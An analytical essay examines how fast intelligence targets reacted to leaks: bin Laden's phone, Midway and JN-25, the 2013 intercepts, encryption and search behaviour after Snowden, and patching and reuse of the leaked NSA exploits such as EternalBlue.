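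### What the call records could settle

The competing explanations predict different dates for the last call. If the *Post* article was responsible, calls should drop off between 17 and 20 August, before the missiles landed. Ronald Kessler's account implies this pattern, because he says the phone was already silent some days before the *Washington Times* article. If the strikes were responsible, calls should continue until the evening of 20 August. If the *Washington Times* article was responsible, calls should continue after the strikes and stop once someone in al-Qaeda could have read the paper.

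In 2002 *Dawn*, relaying a *Newsweek* report, said that American investigators had obtained the phone's bills for 1996 to 1998. Prosecutors had already used them at the embassy bombing trial. A 2001 transcript from *United States of America v. Usama Bin Laden, et al.* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York) describes one entry timed at 12:08 on 15 November 1997, so the records are precise enough to separate events a day apart.

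Al-Qaeda did not use the phone constantly. *Al-Qaeda's Satellite Phone Records Revealed* (Fielding and Gadhery, 2002), a *Sunday Times* article, gave call totals by country, including more than 260 to Britain, more than 200 to Yemen and none to Iraq. The totals add up to a little over 900 calls in about 23 months, or roughly 1.3 a day. If calls came at random at that rate, the chance of a day without any would be e^−1.3, or about 27 per cent, and the chance of three such days in a row would be about 2 per cent. Real calls came in clusters, such as three to the same Kenyan number on 22 January 1998, so quiet spells must have been more common than this. A last call on 19 August would therefore be only weak evidence against the strikes as the cause. Heavy use on 19 August followed by weeks of silence would be fairly strong evidence that the strikes were the cause.

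Fielding and Gadhery, who had the records, wrote that bin Laden stopped using the phone two months after the bombings. If they were right, every account in which he stopped within days is wrong. If he stopped in October, the phone may have run out of prepaid minutes, since al-Fawwaz, who handled the payments from London, was in custody by the end of September.

A phone bill does not show who was speaking. Bin Laden and his senior colleagues may have stopped talking on the phone in August while subordinates kept using it until October, which would reconcile the *Sunday Times* account with the Commission's. Testing this would require the recordings, or at least the NSA's notes on who spoke in each call. Glenn Kessler said he would change his mind if there were an intercept in which an al-Qaeda member named the *Washington Times* and said they must turn off their phones. Evidence of what al-Qaeda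 members in Europe did in the days after 17 August would also help. They could buy the newspapers and had no missiles to fear, so if they suddenly stopped communicating, that would suggest the press reports were the cause.

By late 2001 al-Qaeda treated bin Laden's phone as a tracking device. CBS News relayed a report that a bodyguard had engineered bin Laden's escape from the Tora Bora mountains and was captured with bin Laden's phone. Moroccan officials said he had carried it away from bin Laden as a decoy. If so, al-Qaeda had moved from denial to deception, using the Americans' ability to locate a phone to mislead them.

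### The *Chicago Tribune* and Midway

American officials had made a similar accusation half a century earlier. On 7 June 1942, as the Battle of Midway ended, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known the Japanese plan in advance, and listed the Japanese ships by name. Its correspondent, Stanley Johnston, had apparently seen a secret dispatch while sailing home with survivors of a sunken aircraft carrier. The article attributed the knowledge to naval intelligence and didn't mention codes, but the list was so detailed that an attentive Japanese officer might have guessed that the Americans were reading the fleet's messages.

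The Japanese naval code that the Americans called JN-25 worked in two stages. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook to find a five-digit group, then disguised the group by adding digits from a second book. American codebreakers had to strip off the added digits and reconstruct the codebook entry by entry. They had to redo much of that work whenever the codebook changed.

Japan introduced a new codebook in mid-August 1942, about ten weeks after the *Tribune* article, and some American naval officers blamed the newspaper. The timing lends their view some support, but Japan had also changed the codebook in late May, before the battle and the article, so new editions were evidently normal practice. The Japanese navy had planned the May change for the beginning of April but postponed it because it could not get the books to its scattered ships in time. Ten weeks would therefore have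 been a short time to replace them in response to the article. American marines had also landed on Guadalcanal on 7 August, which gave Japan a separate reason to worry about captured codebooks.

The nature of the change is stronger evidence than its date, because Japan issued a new edition of the same system. A navy that believed the enemy was reading its code would have had good reason to abandon the system. The Americans eventually broke the new edition, and in April 1943 they read a message giving the travel plans of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet, and shot down his aircraft. Historians have found no Japanese document that connects the August change to the *Tribune*. That is fairly good evidence that the article did no harm, though the Japanese military burned many of its files at the surrender.

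Publicity about the article may have been riskier than the article. The radio commentator Walter Winchell hinted at the codebreaking in July 1942. The Justice Department then took the *Tribune* before a grand jury, which drew more attention to the story. The prosecution failed because the Navy would not let its witnesses explain what secret the article had revealed. On 31 August a congressman said in the House of Representatives that the Navy had broken the Japanese code, but even this produced no known response.

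Japan's defeat at Midway was also a much better clue that its code was insecure than anything in a newspaper. It had sent four aircraft carriers to surprise Midway and lost all of them to an American fleet that was waiting. Its officers seem to have blamed bad luck and sightings by American aircraft and submarines. If the defeat did not persuade them that the code was insecure, the *Tribune* article probably would not have either.

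### The intercepts of August 2013

In early August 2013 the United States closed about twenty embassies and consulates, mostly in the Middle East and Africa, because of a suspected al-Qaeda plot. The *New York Times* learned whose messages had prompted the alarm but withheld the names at officials' request. On 4 August the McClatchy newspapers identified the men as Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, and Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the head of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. The *Times* then published the names.

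On 29 September Eric Schmitt and Michael Schmidt reported in the *Times* that American analysts had seen a sharp drop in terrorists' use of an important communications channel since those stories. Officials told them that the damage was more immediate than any yet caused by Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor whose disclosures had begun that June. One official said that the terrorists had not gone completely silent but that the quality of the intercepts had fallen. The terrorists' response therefore took no more than eight weeks.

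This case against the press is stronger than the one about bin Laden's phone. The articles identified two people and a recent exchange between them, so both men could work out which channel to avoid, and avoiding it took little effort. The officials also described a measured fall in traffic while it was happening.

Still, the measurements are not public. Even without McClatchy's report, Zawahiri and Wuhayshi could have inferred from the closing of twenty embassies that someone knew about the plot. The United States was also carrying out a series of drone strikes in Yemen, which gave people there a strong reason to avoid using any device. McClatchy's editors answered that their information came from Yemen, where it was already widely known. Snowden's disclosures were another possible cause, though one official thought their effects would take longer to appear.

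The officials who supplied these accounts had their own interests. On 7 August the *Daily Beast* reported that the two men had been on a "conference call" with more than twenty other al-Qaeda figures. *Anatomy of an Al Qaeda “Conference Call”* (Harper's, 2013) called the story a fraud that dubious sources had fed to the reporter Eli Lake for political purposes. It added that Lake had co-written another false story in 2011, based on official sources, which said that bin Laden had reached for a weapon and used a woman as a shield. This is a reason to want figures from someone other than officials, though it doesn't show that they invented the drop in traffic.

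In all three cases, the government acted on its intelligence at almost the same time as the press wrote about it, because a battle, a missile strike or a mass closure of embassies makes reporters ask what the government knew. The effect of a press report can therefore rarely be separated from the effect of government action in the public record. A cleaner test would need a story about a collection method that the government was not visibly using at the time. One example is Seymour Hersh's 1975 sentence about cable taps, after which the Okhotsk tap apparently kept working for about six years.

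### Harm that secrecy hides

James Bruce, then a senior CIA officer, argued in 2003 that such disputes miss most of the damage. In *Laws and Leaks of Classified Intelligence*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, he wrote that foreign governments and terrorists study the American press closely. Each article adds a little to what they know, and over the years they learn to hide from methods that used to work. The agencies can see the resulting losses but cannot prove them in public without revealing which methods have failed and which still work. Bruce concluded that the country underestimated the harm, and he wanted stronger laws against leaks.

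This argument is clearly right that officials may withhold proof of a leak's harm to protect the secret. The *Tribune* prosecution failed because the Navy would not explain the secret in court. Ronald Kessler says the agencies never publicly blamed Cannistraro because they did not want to draw more attention to the interception of terrorists' calls. The absence of public proof is therefore not evidence that leaks are harmless.

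But the absence of proof is not evidence of harm either. If agencies stay silent both when a leak has hurt them and when it has not, outsiders can infer nothing from their silence. The claim that harm is cumulative is even harder to test, because it does not require a visible change after any single article, so no case can count against it. Critics of new restrictions can reasonably answer that a claim nobody can test should not decide whether reporters go to prison. The story about bin Laden's phone shows the danger of accepting such claims unchecked. Glenn Kessler described it as the main example that supporters of new laws against the press relied on. It had passed from office talk into a book, an official report and a presidential press conference before anyone outside the government checked the earlier newspapers, and the White House gave it up within three days.

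Requiring governments to prove every harm in public can go too far, because it would treat the best-kept secrets as worthless. The evidence officials need should depend on what they are asking for. An editor might delay a story for a few weeks on an official's word, as *Aviation Week* did with the KH-11, because a short delay does readers little harm, but a criminal law that lasts for decades needs stronger evidence.

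People with security clearances could test Bruce's claim. They could list disclosures as they appeared, before anyone knew the results, and compare the change in each exposed method's yield with the change for similar methods that the press had not mentioned. A steady decline in the exposed group would support Bruce even if no single article could be blamed. They could publish the overall result without naming a method. They would need to count the disclosures that changed nothing, which the NSA admitted leaving out of the list it drew up after September 2001.

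## Encryption and online behaviour after the Snowden disclosures

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order requiring Verizon, an American telephone company, to give the NSA records of its customers' calls. Edward Snowden had copied the order along with many other documents, and newspapers published articles based on them for years. Kampiles had sold one manual to one government, but Snowden's documents described dozens of collection methods, and anyone could read about them, including internet companies and millions of people whom the NSA had no interest in watching. Much of the response came from these companies and people, and it is easier to measure than anything al-Qaeda did.

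### What the documents exposed

The day after the Verizon story, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* described PRISM, under which the NSA obtained foreigners' e-mails, chats and files from nine American internet companies, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Facebook. In September newspapers reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had worked to weaken or get round commercial encryption. On 30 October the *Post* revealed that the two agencies were copying traffic from the private cables linking Google's and Yahoo's data centres. An account published in 2014 described NSA staff opening parcels of American-made network equipment to plant bugs before delivery.

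These methods require different countermeasures. If a user's computer encrypts the link to a company such as Google, someone tapping the cable sees only scrambled data, but Google still has a readable copy that the NSA can obtain with a PRISM order. End-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo, protects the contents of a message from both methods. But it usually leaves a record of who contacted whom, and it does not help if the NSA has broken into the recipient's phone.

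### Al-Qaeda's new software

In May 2014 Recorded Future (2014), an American company that analyses public web data, published a timeline of jihadist encryption software. Since 2007 al-Qaeda's supporters had used Mujahideen Secrets, a program from the propaganda group Global Islamic Media Front (GIMF). GIMF added a version for instant messaging in February 2013. After the leaks, GIMF released a program for mobile phones in September, ISIS released its own program in November, and al-Qaeda's Al-Fajr Technical Committee released another in December. Recorded Future placed all three releases within three to five months of the leaks, although MEMRI, an institute that monitors jihadist media, dates the last to 10 December, just over six months after the first story. In NPR's *Big Data Firm Says It Can Link Snowden Data To Changed Terrorist* (2014), Recorded Future's chief executive, Christopher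 Ahlberg, called the evidence "as close to proof that you can get".

The best support for this claim is a notice on the September program's download page, which Recorded Future quoted in a second post. In the notice, GIMF told users to take precautions because of news that global companies were cooperating with intelligence agencies. GIMF had evidently followed the PRISM story and was using it to promote the software. But it might have started writing the program before June, since phones were an obvious next step after instant messaging.

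The other two programs also have ordinary explanations. Al-Qaeda had set up the Al-Fajr committee in September 2012, nine months before the leaks, to improve its supporters' technical skills. ISIS was breaking away from al-Qaeda in late 2013 and had reason to want its own software. GIMF promptly warned people not to trust that software.

NPR reported that the new programs had replaced homemade algorithms with better public ones. The improvement may have been smaller than NPR implied, because GIMF had advertised the 2007 program as containing "the five best encryption algorithms". Critics also questioned Recorded Future's independence because the company was a registered NSA vendor, which NPR had not told its listeners (Common Dreams, 2014).

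### 198 mentions of encryption

In September 2014 another security company, Flashpoint, reached the opposite conclusion after tracking software releases and online discussion. It found that the encryption methods jihadists used in public had not changed significantly since the leaks, according to The Register's *Jihadi terrorists DIDN'T encrypt their comms 'cos of Snowden leaks*. The newer programs mainly extended established methods to instant messaging and phones.

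Vice reported that Flashpoint had searched more than 2.5 million posts on 38 jihadist forums. Turton reports in *Study finds no increase in jihadists’ use of encryption since Snowden leaks* that the Arabic word for encryption appeared 198 times, with 156 mentions between May 2012 and May 2013 and only 42 after the leaks began. That is 12 mentions a month before the leaks and about three a month afterwards. Flashpoint argued that mentions should have risen if the leaks had spurred jihadists to adopt encryption.

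This is weak evidence for such a firm conclusion. Mentions were so rare, at one in every 12,600 posts, that a couple of long discussions could account for the difference. Flashpoint thought that new software, such as GIMF's February 2013 release, prompted more discussion than the leaks did, so the earlier period was probably unusually busy. Someone who had just learned how much the NSA collected might also have stopped discussing security on a public forum. A fall in public discussion is therefore consistent with both indifference and greater caution. Flashpoint acknowledged that it could not see private discussions and that a definite answer would require classified or inside information.

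The release dates of jihadist encryption programs are also weak evidence, because they do not show when the programmers started work, how many people used the software, or whether it protected them. Schneier argued in *The Security of al Qaeda Encryption Software* that the NSA usually has more success attacking flaws in a program than attacking the underlying algorithm, and guessed that in this case it broke into users' computers. Jihadist software could also make its users easier to find. Schneier notes in *Entries Tagged "al Qaeda"* that a 2010 NSA document described how an analyst could search intercepted traffic for people using Mujahideen Secrets on an iPhone. Wider use of such programs after the leaks might therefore have helped the NSA.

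Jihadists' statements about e-mail, and their use of it, are more revealing. MEMRI reports that on 30 August 2013 a senior member of a leading forum warned others against Gmail because, he said, Google was part of the NSA. He was astonished that senior writers still used it 12 weeks after the PRISM story. In March 2014 *Inspire*, the English-language magazine of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, suspended its e-mail addresses for "technical and security reasons". Yet in April al-Qaeda's own media wing invited readers to send questions to a Yahoo address. This suggests that al-Qaeda had not abandoned the companies named in the leaks, although a mailbox for the public needs less protection than one for planning attacks. Recorded Future also found no evidence that al-Qaeda had given up American services.

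Officials with access to the intercepts described a faster response. Michael Morell, deputy director of the CIA until August 2013, said that before he left "we were watching the adversaries change their approach". If so, the first changes came less than three months after the disclosures began. That November the director of GCHQ, Iain Lobban, said that terrorist groups had discussed which communications products to switch to. Neither man gave an example that outsiders could check, and the official reviews of the damage are mostly secret. The more careful groups probably did change their habits quickly, since doing so took little effort, but there is no good public estimate of how many did.

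### Typewriters, routers and fighter jets

Some governments left a clearer record of their response because they had to buy equipment. On 11 July 2013, five weeks after the first Snowden story, the newspaper *Izvestia* reported that Russia's Federal Guard Service was ordering 20 electric typewriters. A source in the service said one reason to put more documents on paper was Snowden's revelations, including a report that the NSA had listened to Dmitry Medvedev at a London summit. The order extended Russian agencies' existing practice of typing some of their most secret papers.

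In 2012, China's central government approved 60 products from Cisco, the American network equipment maker, for state purchase. By late 2014 it approved none, Reuters reported in February 2015. The leaks gave Beijing good reason to distrust American routers, but it also wanted to help Chinese manufacturers. It may also have been retaliating for a congressional committee's October 2012 recommendation that American companies avoid equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE.

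Brazil and Germany reacted to reports about their own leaders. In November 2013, two months after reports that the NSA had spied on her communications, President Dilma Rousseff ordered federal bodies to use state-run networks and e-mail. In December Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's. A government source told Reuters that the spying had ruined Boeing's chances, although the Swedish jets were also cheaper. In June 2014, eight months after reports that the NSA had targeted Angela Merkel's phone, Germany announced that it would end Verizon's contract to run government networks.

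Only some of these responses were countermeasures. The typewriters and the state e-mail system could reduce what the NSA collected if officials used them. Brazil's choice of jets punished the United States but hid nothing from the NSA. Mike Rogers, then chairman of the House intelligence committee, said in January 2014 that foreign states had begun to make changes that would cost the American armed forces billions of dollars, but he did not specify the changes.

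### The companies that carried the traffic

The response lag is clearest for the data-centre taps, because the *Post*'s article exposed a specific method and encrypting the links between data centres directly countered it. Yahoo announced in November 2013 that it would encrypt its links, and finished on 31 March 2014, five months after the article.

Google's timing is harder to interpret. It had approved a similar project in 2012 and told the *Post* in September 2013 that it had sped up the work in June. It was therefore already encrypting the links when the *Post* revealed the taps, and had built much of this countermeasure before it knew of them. PRISM and general embarrassment probably explain the faster pace, but PRISM did not depend on the links, because it obtained data from the companies by legal order.

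Website encryption took longer to spread because millions of site owners had to act. HTTPS encrypts pages as they travel between a website and a browser. Firefox measurements show that about 40 per cent of page loads used it at the end of 2015, half in early 2017, and 81 per cent in February 2020. HTTPS use did not jump suddenly in June 2013, and the published Firefox series starts only after the leaks, so it cannot show whether growth accelerated.

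One important cause was Let's Encrypt, a service that gives website owners free certificates, the digital credentials needed for HTTPS, and largely automates their installation. It opened to the public in December 2015. Its founders had been planning it since 2012 and set up the organisation behind it in May 2013, a few weeks before the leaks. Snowden's disclosures did not give them the idea, but may have made it easier to find sponsors.

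Snowden's influence on technical standards is clearer. In May 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, which told engineers to design against mass surveillance where they could, whatever its motive. In August 2018 the task force released a new version of TLS, the encryption protocol that HTTPS relies on. That version hides more of the opening exchange between browser and website. The engineers had agreed on the principle within a year of the disclosures but took another four years to finish this standard, partly because they also wanted to make connections faster and had to avoid breaking older equipment.

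Messaging companies could move faster because they controlled the software on both phones. Apple had offered end-to-end encryption in iMessage since 2011. WhatsApp began introducing it on Android phones in November 2014 and finished extending it to all of its more than one billion users on 5 April 2016.

A terrorist who had never heard of PRISM got this protection by updating an app, so the response lag in such a case depends on the company's engineers. The company has its own reasons to act, such as keeping foreign customers. An ordinary app also offers better cover than jihadist software, because the NSA cannot single out a suspect merely for using WhatsApp. By 2016 jihadists were relying heavily on products made for the general public, and Flashpoint's *Tech For Jihad* (2016) listed secure browsers, protected e-mail services and virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet address.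 Jihadists knew about some of these tools before Snowden's disclosures. According to Bellingcat's *The Jihadists' Digital Toolbox* (2016), Tor, a browser that conceals its users' location, became much more popular on jihadist forums in the summer of 2008.

### Clapper's seven years

On 25 April 2016, less than three weeks after WhatsApp finished rolling out end-to-end encryption, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told reporters that the Snowden leaks had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by "about seven years" (The Christian Science Monitor, *New encryption technology is aiding terrorists, intelligence director says*). He said this had profoundly affected American intelligence collection, particularly against terrorists.

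When a reporter from The Intercept pressed Clapper to explain the figure, he attributed it to the NSA and said that what the agency "had forecasted for seven years ahead, three years ago, was accelerated to now". Taken literally, this means that the NSA predicted in 2013 how much encryption people would be using in 2020, and that people reached that level in 2016, four years early. The acceleration is seven years only if the forecast was for 2023. Clapper may have been speaking loosely, but he was the only public source for the estimate.

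The NSA has not published the forecast, so outsiders can't tell whether it counted websites, messages or phones. A journalist requested the analysis under the Freedom of Information Act on the day Clapper spoke. MuckRock's *NSA analysis of post-Snowden spread of strong encryption* (2016) shows that the agency eventually refused the request but had filed the case number under a different subject, so the refusal doesn't confirm that the analysis exists.

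The forecast might also have been wrong for reasons unrelated to Snowden. Predicting the spread of a technology seven years ahead is difficult, and the NSA may have underestimated how cheap encryption would become or how quickly a few large companies could give it to everyone. Clapper attributed the whole error to the leaks. They probably did speed up the adoption of encryption, for example on the links between Yahoo's data centres. The Intercept, which had published many of the documents, readily agreed that they had. But iMessage and the plan for Let's Encrypt came before June 2013, and the leaks alone seem unlikely to have brought adoption forward by seven years.

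### Readers who stayed away

Ordinary users could have responded by encrypting more or by avoiding topics that might attract attention. Two studies looked for such avoidance. When fear of surveillance or punishment discourages people from doing something lawful, lawyers call this a chilling effect.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose the articles from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell by 19 per cent (Penney gives 19.5), from 2,775,709 before June 2013 to 2,249,095 afterwards.

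A fall in the average could simply reflect a decline that was already under way. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, a method for studying an event that affects everyone at once and so leaves no untouched group for comparison. The researcher takes many measurements before and after the event, fits a straight line to each period, and checks whether the second line starts where the first would have continued. In symbols,

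*Y* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D* + β₃*s* + ε,

where *Y* is the number of views in a month and *t* counts months from the start of the study. *D* is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, *s* counts months since June 2013, and ε is whatever the lines fail to explain. The coefficient β₁ is the monthly growth before the leaks, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop when they began, and β₃ is any change in the growth rate afterwards.

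Penney's first model estimated the sudden drop at 995,085 views, a third of the total for May 2013. The fall in the average was much smaller because views were rising in both periods, which hides part of the drop when whole periods are compared. The regression instead compares June 2013 with the level expected from the earlier trend.

The estimate depends heavily on those trends, and Penney found that two unusual months, November 2012 and July 2014, influenced them. Israel and Hamas were fighting in both months, which would have sent people to some of these articles whatever they thought of the NSA. A spike near the end of the series tilts the second line upwards and lowers its starting point, so it exaggerates the sudden drop and can hide a gradual decline. When Penney allowed for such news, he found that views had been growing before June 2013 and fell steadily afterwards. A comparison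 group of articles about other security topics showed no similar effect.

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost, praised Penney's care but noted that his figures covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. The move to phones could explain a gradual decline, but not a sudden drop. The time of year might explain part of the drop, since many students stop writing essays in June and the data included only one earlier summer for comparison. But both factors should have affected the comparison articles too, unless their readers were very different.

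Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney considered this noteworthy because his other questions got lower ratings, but it is still below the midpoint. A drop of a third in readership seems large when survey answers leaned against avoiding the subject. Some of the effect is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful.

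Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends to track 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters had scored each term for sensitivity. The Signpost reports their main result as a 5 per cent fall in searches for sensitive terms. According to Priceonomics, people in the United States and abroad searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the government, such as "nerve agent", but only users outside the United States also searched less for personally sensitive terms, such as "gender reassignment".

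Google Trends reports a term's share of a sample of searches, so these percentages do not translate into numbers of people. The data also cannot show where the missing searches went. In Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker suggested that some foreign users might switch to search engines outside the United States. Those users would have been evading surveillance, whereas anyone who stopped searching would have given up information they were entitled to read.

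It is also unclear how long the effects lasted. Penney cites work by Sören Preibusch, who studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor until January 2014. Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour immediately after the leaks, but the changes "faded quickly".

### How the agencies adapted

The agencies could still collect messages without breaking the new encryption. They could hack into a phone and read messages before the app encrypted them or after it decrypted them. This costs more per person than copying traffic from a cable, so the agencies have to choose their targets more carefully. Police forces found another way around encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch police announced that they had broken into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. Until 2021 the FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone service, Anom, which had more than 12,000 devices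 in use by people who had bought them to avoid the police.

PRISM kept working after it was exposed, because companies must obey lawful orders and most people did not stop using Gmail. The government reports about 89,000 foreign targets in 2013 under the law that authorises PRISM, and about 269,000 in 2023. These figures do not measure how much useful intelligence was collected, and end-to-end encryption must have reduced what some of the companies could hand over.

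Intelligence agencies lost much more of the access they had gained by tapping unencrypted traffic. In *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (2023), the engineer Stephen Farrell recalled that most e-mail travelled between mail servers unencrypted in 2013, and estimated that more than 90 per cent was encrypted by 2023. Governments have since put more pressure on technology companies. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after the British government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data.

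American officials have partly changed their minds about encryption. Clapper told reporters in 2016 that the spread of encryption was "not a good thing" from the intelligence agencies' standpoint. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into several American telephone companies, the government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

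## Leaked state hacking tools: how fast targets patched and attackers reused them

On 14 April 2017 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of programs for breaking into Windows computers. The programs came from the Equation Group, a hacking team that Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) links to the NSA. The KH-11 manual had shown its Soviet readers how to hide from the satellite, and Snowden's documents had described NSA methods, but the Shadow Brokers released working tools. Anyone who downloaded the files could attack other people with them, and someone used them in an attack within four weeks.

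### What a patch does

Spy agencies use hacking tools to copy information from their targets' computers. Such a tool often combines an exploit, which uses a software flaw to gain access, with an implant, a program that stays on the machine and carries out the intruder's commands. An exploit is called a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know of the flaw. A zero-day may work on almost any computer that runs the software, including those in the country that made the tool.

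The countermeasure to a leaked hacking tool is a patch, an update that removes the flaw the tool exploits. The maker releases it on a known day, usually with a reference number, so historians can date it far more precisely than the first tarpaulin over a Soviet missile. But a patch works only once it is installed, so the response lag depends on how quickly the maker writes it and how quickly millions of users install it. Microsoft has much less control over when people install a Windows patch than over when it is released.

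### From the first release to NotPetya

The Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016, releasing samples of hacking tools and offering the rest to the highest bidder, according to *Buckeye*, a report by the American security company Symantec. In January 2017 they published a list of the tools they held. Microsoft released patch MS17-010 on 14 March, and the group released the Windows tools a month later.

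On 12 May a program called WannaCry began spreading from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding money to unlock them. NotPetya followed on 27 June and left infected machines unusable. Both spread using EternalBlue, one of the leaked exploits. Axios puts their combined damage in the billions of dollars.

| Date | Event | Days from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2016 | Earliest known use of an Equation Group tool by Buckeye, another hacking group | −348 |
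| August 2016 | Shadow Brokers release samples | about −200 |
| January 2017 | Shadow Brokers list their tools | about −60 |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | Shadow Brokers publish the Windows tools | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya | 105 |

Windows users had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry struck. If WannaCry's makers worked from the published tools, they needed at most 28 days to use EternalBlue in a global attack.

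### How Microsoft got ahead of the leak

Microsoft responded to the April release the same day with *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), which lists twelve exploits and states that the company had already patched nine of them. The other three did not work on any supported version of Windows or of Exchange, Microsoft's e-mail server software. The March patch covered four of the nine, including EternalBlue. Microsoft had patched four others between 2008 and 2014, according to their bulletin numbers, and had fixed the last before it released Windows Vista.

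The Equation Group kept exploits for years after Microsoft fixed the flaws. It may have done so because some of its targets never installed updates, or because nobody deleted the old files.

The March patch came suspiciously close to the leak. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) noted that Microsoft normally thanks whoever reports a flaw but named nobody for MS17-010. A spokesperson said the company might omit a name for several reasons, such as when an employee found the flaw or the finder asked for anonymity. According to Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017), Microsoft also said only reporters had contacted it about the material the Shadow Brokers had released. That statement does not rule out a warning about the flaws before the release.

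The NSA is the most likely source of such a warning, because its staff could recognise the names on the January list. It would be a remarkable coincidence if Microsoft had found the flaws unaided and fixed the targets of four leaked exploits in a single patch a month before the exploits were published. Microsoft took about two months to release the patch if the NSA warned it in January, or about seven if the warning came soon after the first samples in August.

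A better documented case suggests that two months would have been fairly quick. In September 2018 Symantec reported another Windows flaw that attackers were already using. Microsoft patched it about six months later, on 12 March 2019.

Microsoft was slower to protect users of Windows versions it had stopped supporting. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft issued an emergency patch for Windows XP only after WannaCry had begun to spread. On 13 June, 60 days after the leak, it released further updates for exploits on the Shadow Brokers' list. Owners of these systems could hardly have patched in time, though many could have replaced them years earlier.

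### How many people installed it

WannaCry's success depended on users who had not patched. Microsoft found that the exploit code worked only on unpatched computers running Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 or earlier versions of Windows. Several measurements show how many such computers remained, but they cover different groups of people.

In the days after the outbreak, the antivirus company Avast checked customers who used its network scanner. Avast's *WannaCry update* reported that about 15 per cent of them had not installed the March patch, and that the figure for all PCs could be much higher. Avast's customers had installed antivirus software, so they were probably more careful than average.

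Between 1 and 12 July, 109 to 120 days after the patch, people scanned their own networks with a free tool written by a researcher named Erez. Help Net Security's *EternalBlue vulnerability scanner statistics reveal there are exposed hosts worldwide* reports that about 537,000 computers responded and 60,000 of them, or 11 per cent, were vulnerable. Erez told Threatpost that he had expected 7 or 8 per cent. He had reason to expect a low figure, because anyone who ran the tool already knew about the problem, and both WannaCry and NotPetya had been in the news.

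Large organisations can patch almost all their machines. One in France found only two vulnerable machines among roughly 10,000. But a single unpatched computer may let an attacker into a network, so an average of 11 per cent vulnerable would leave most large networks exposed if the vulnerable machines were evenly spread. The spread was probably uneven, since three countries accounted for nearly 31,000 of the 60,000 vulnerable machines.

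About a year after WannaCry, Avast told Tech Monitor that 29 per cent of Windows PCs worldwide were still vulnerable. The share was 10 per cent in the United States, 14 per cent in Britain, and 40 per cent in Russia and Argentina. The 15 and 29 per cent figures may well describe different populations, so the increase is not evidence that people were removing the patch. The differences between countries are more informative, if Avast measured them all in the same way.

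A small number of machines were still exposed years later. Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, counted 5,565 vulnerable computers reachable from the internet in July 2022. The count excludes machines inside company networks, which attackers can reach after infecting another computer on the same network.

Attackers kept using EternalBlue for as long as it worked. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* tracked malware that used it from May 2017 to September 2019. In 2019, WannaCry was still detected nearly four times as often as all other ransomware using the exploit combined. Many of these detections probably came from leftover copies, because WannaCry spreads without anyone directing it. SecurityWeek adds that many unpatched machines were infected repeatedly.

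Slow patching may also have helped the NSA. If 40 per cent of Russian PCs were still vulnerable a year after the patch, the agency could in principle have kept collecting intelligence from some of them. But the most valuable targets were probably among the first to patch, and every other intelligence service could by then use the same exploit.

### Groups that already had the tools

Another outside group obtained Equation Group tools before the Shadow Brokers did. Symantec found that Buckeye, which Axios describes as linked to China, used a variant of the leaked DoublePulsar implant against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and attacked an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. These attacks came 379 days before the Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar.

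Buckeye delivered the implant with its own exploit, which relied on two Windows flaws. Two of the leaked Equation Group exploits also used one of these flaws, and Microsoft fixed it with the March 2017 patch. The other was the flaw Symantec reported in 2018, which Microsoft patched almost three years after the attack in Hong Kong.

Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tools. It thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt them from network traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack, and considers a poorly secured server or a disloyal insider a less likely source. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar could run on newer versions of Windows than the leaked one, so Buckeye cannot simply have received an early copy of the Shadow Brokers' files. Symantec also never saw Buckeye use the Equation Group's control software, which suggests Buckeye had only a few of the tools.

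*Jian*, by the Israeli security company Check Point, describes an even earlier copy. The Equation Group's exploit EpMe, which dates from 2013 or before, gave intruders full control of a computer they had already entered. Check Point concluded that APT31, a hacking group affiliated with China, cloned EpMe in 2014 and was using the clone by 2015. The company named the clone Jian, after a double-edged Chinese sword. Staff at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, caught the clone and told Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017.

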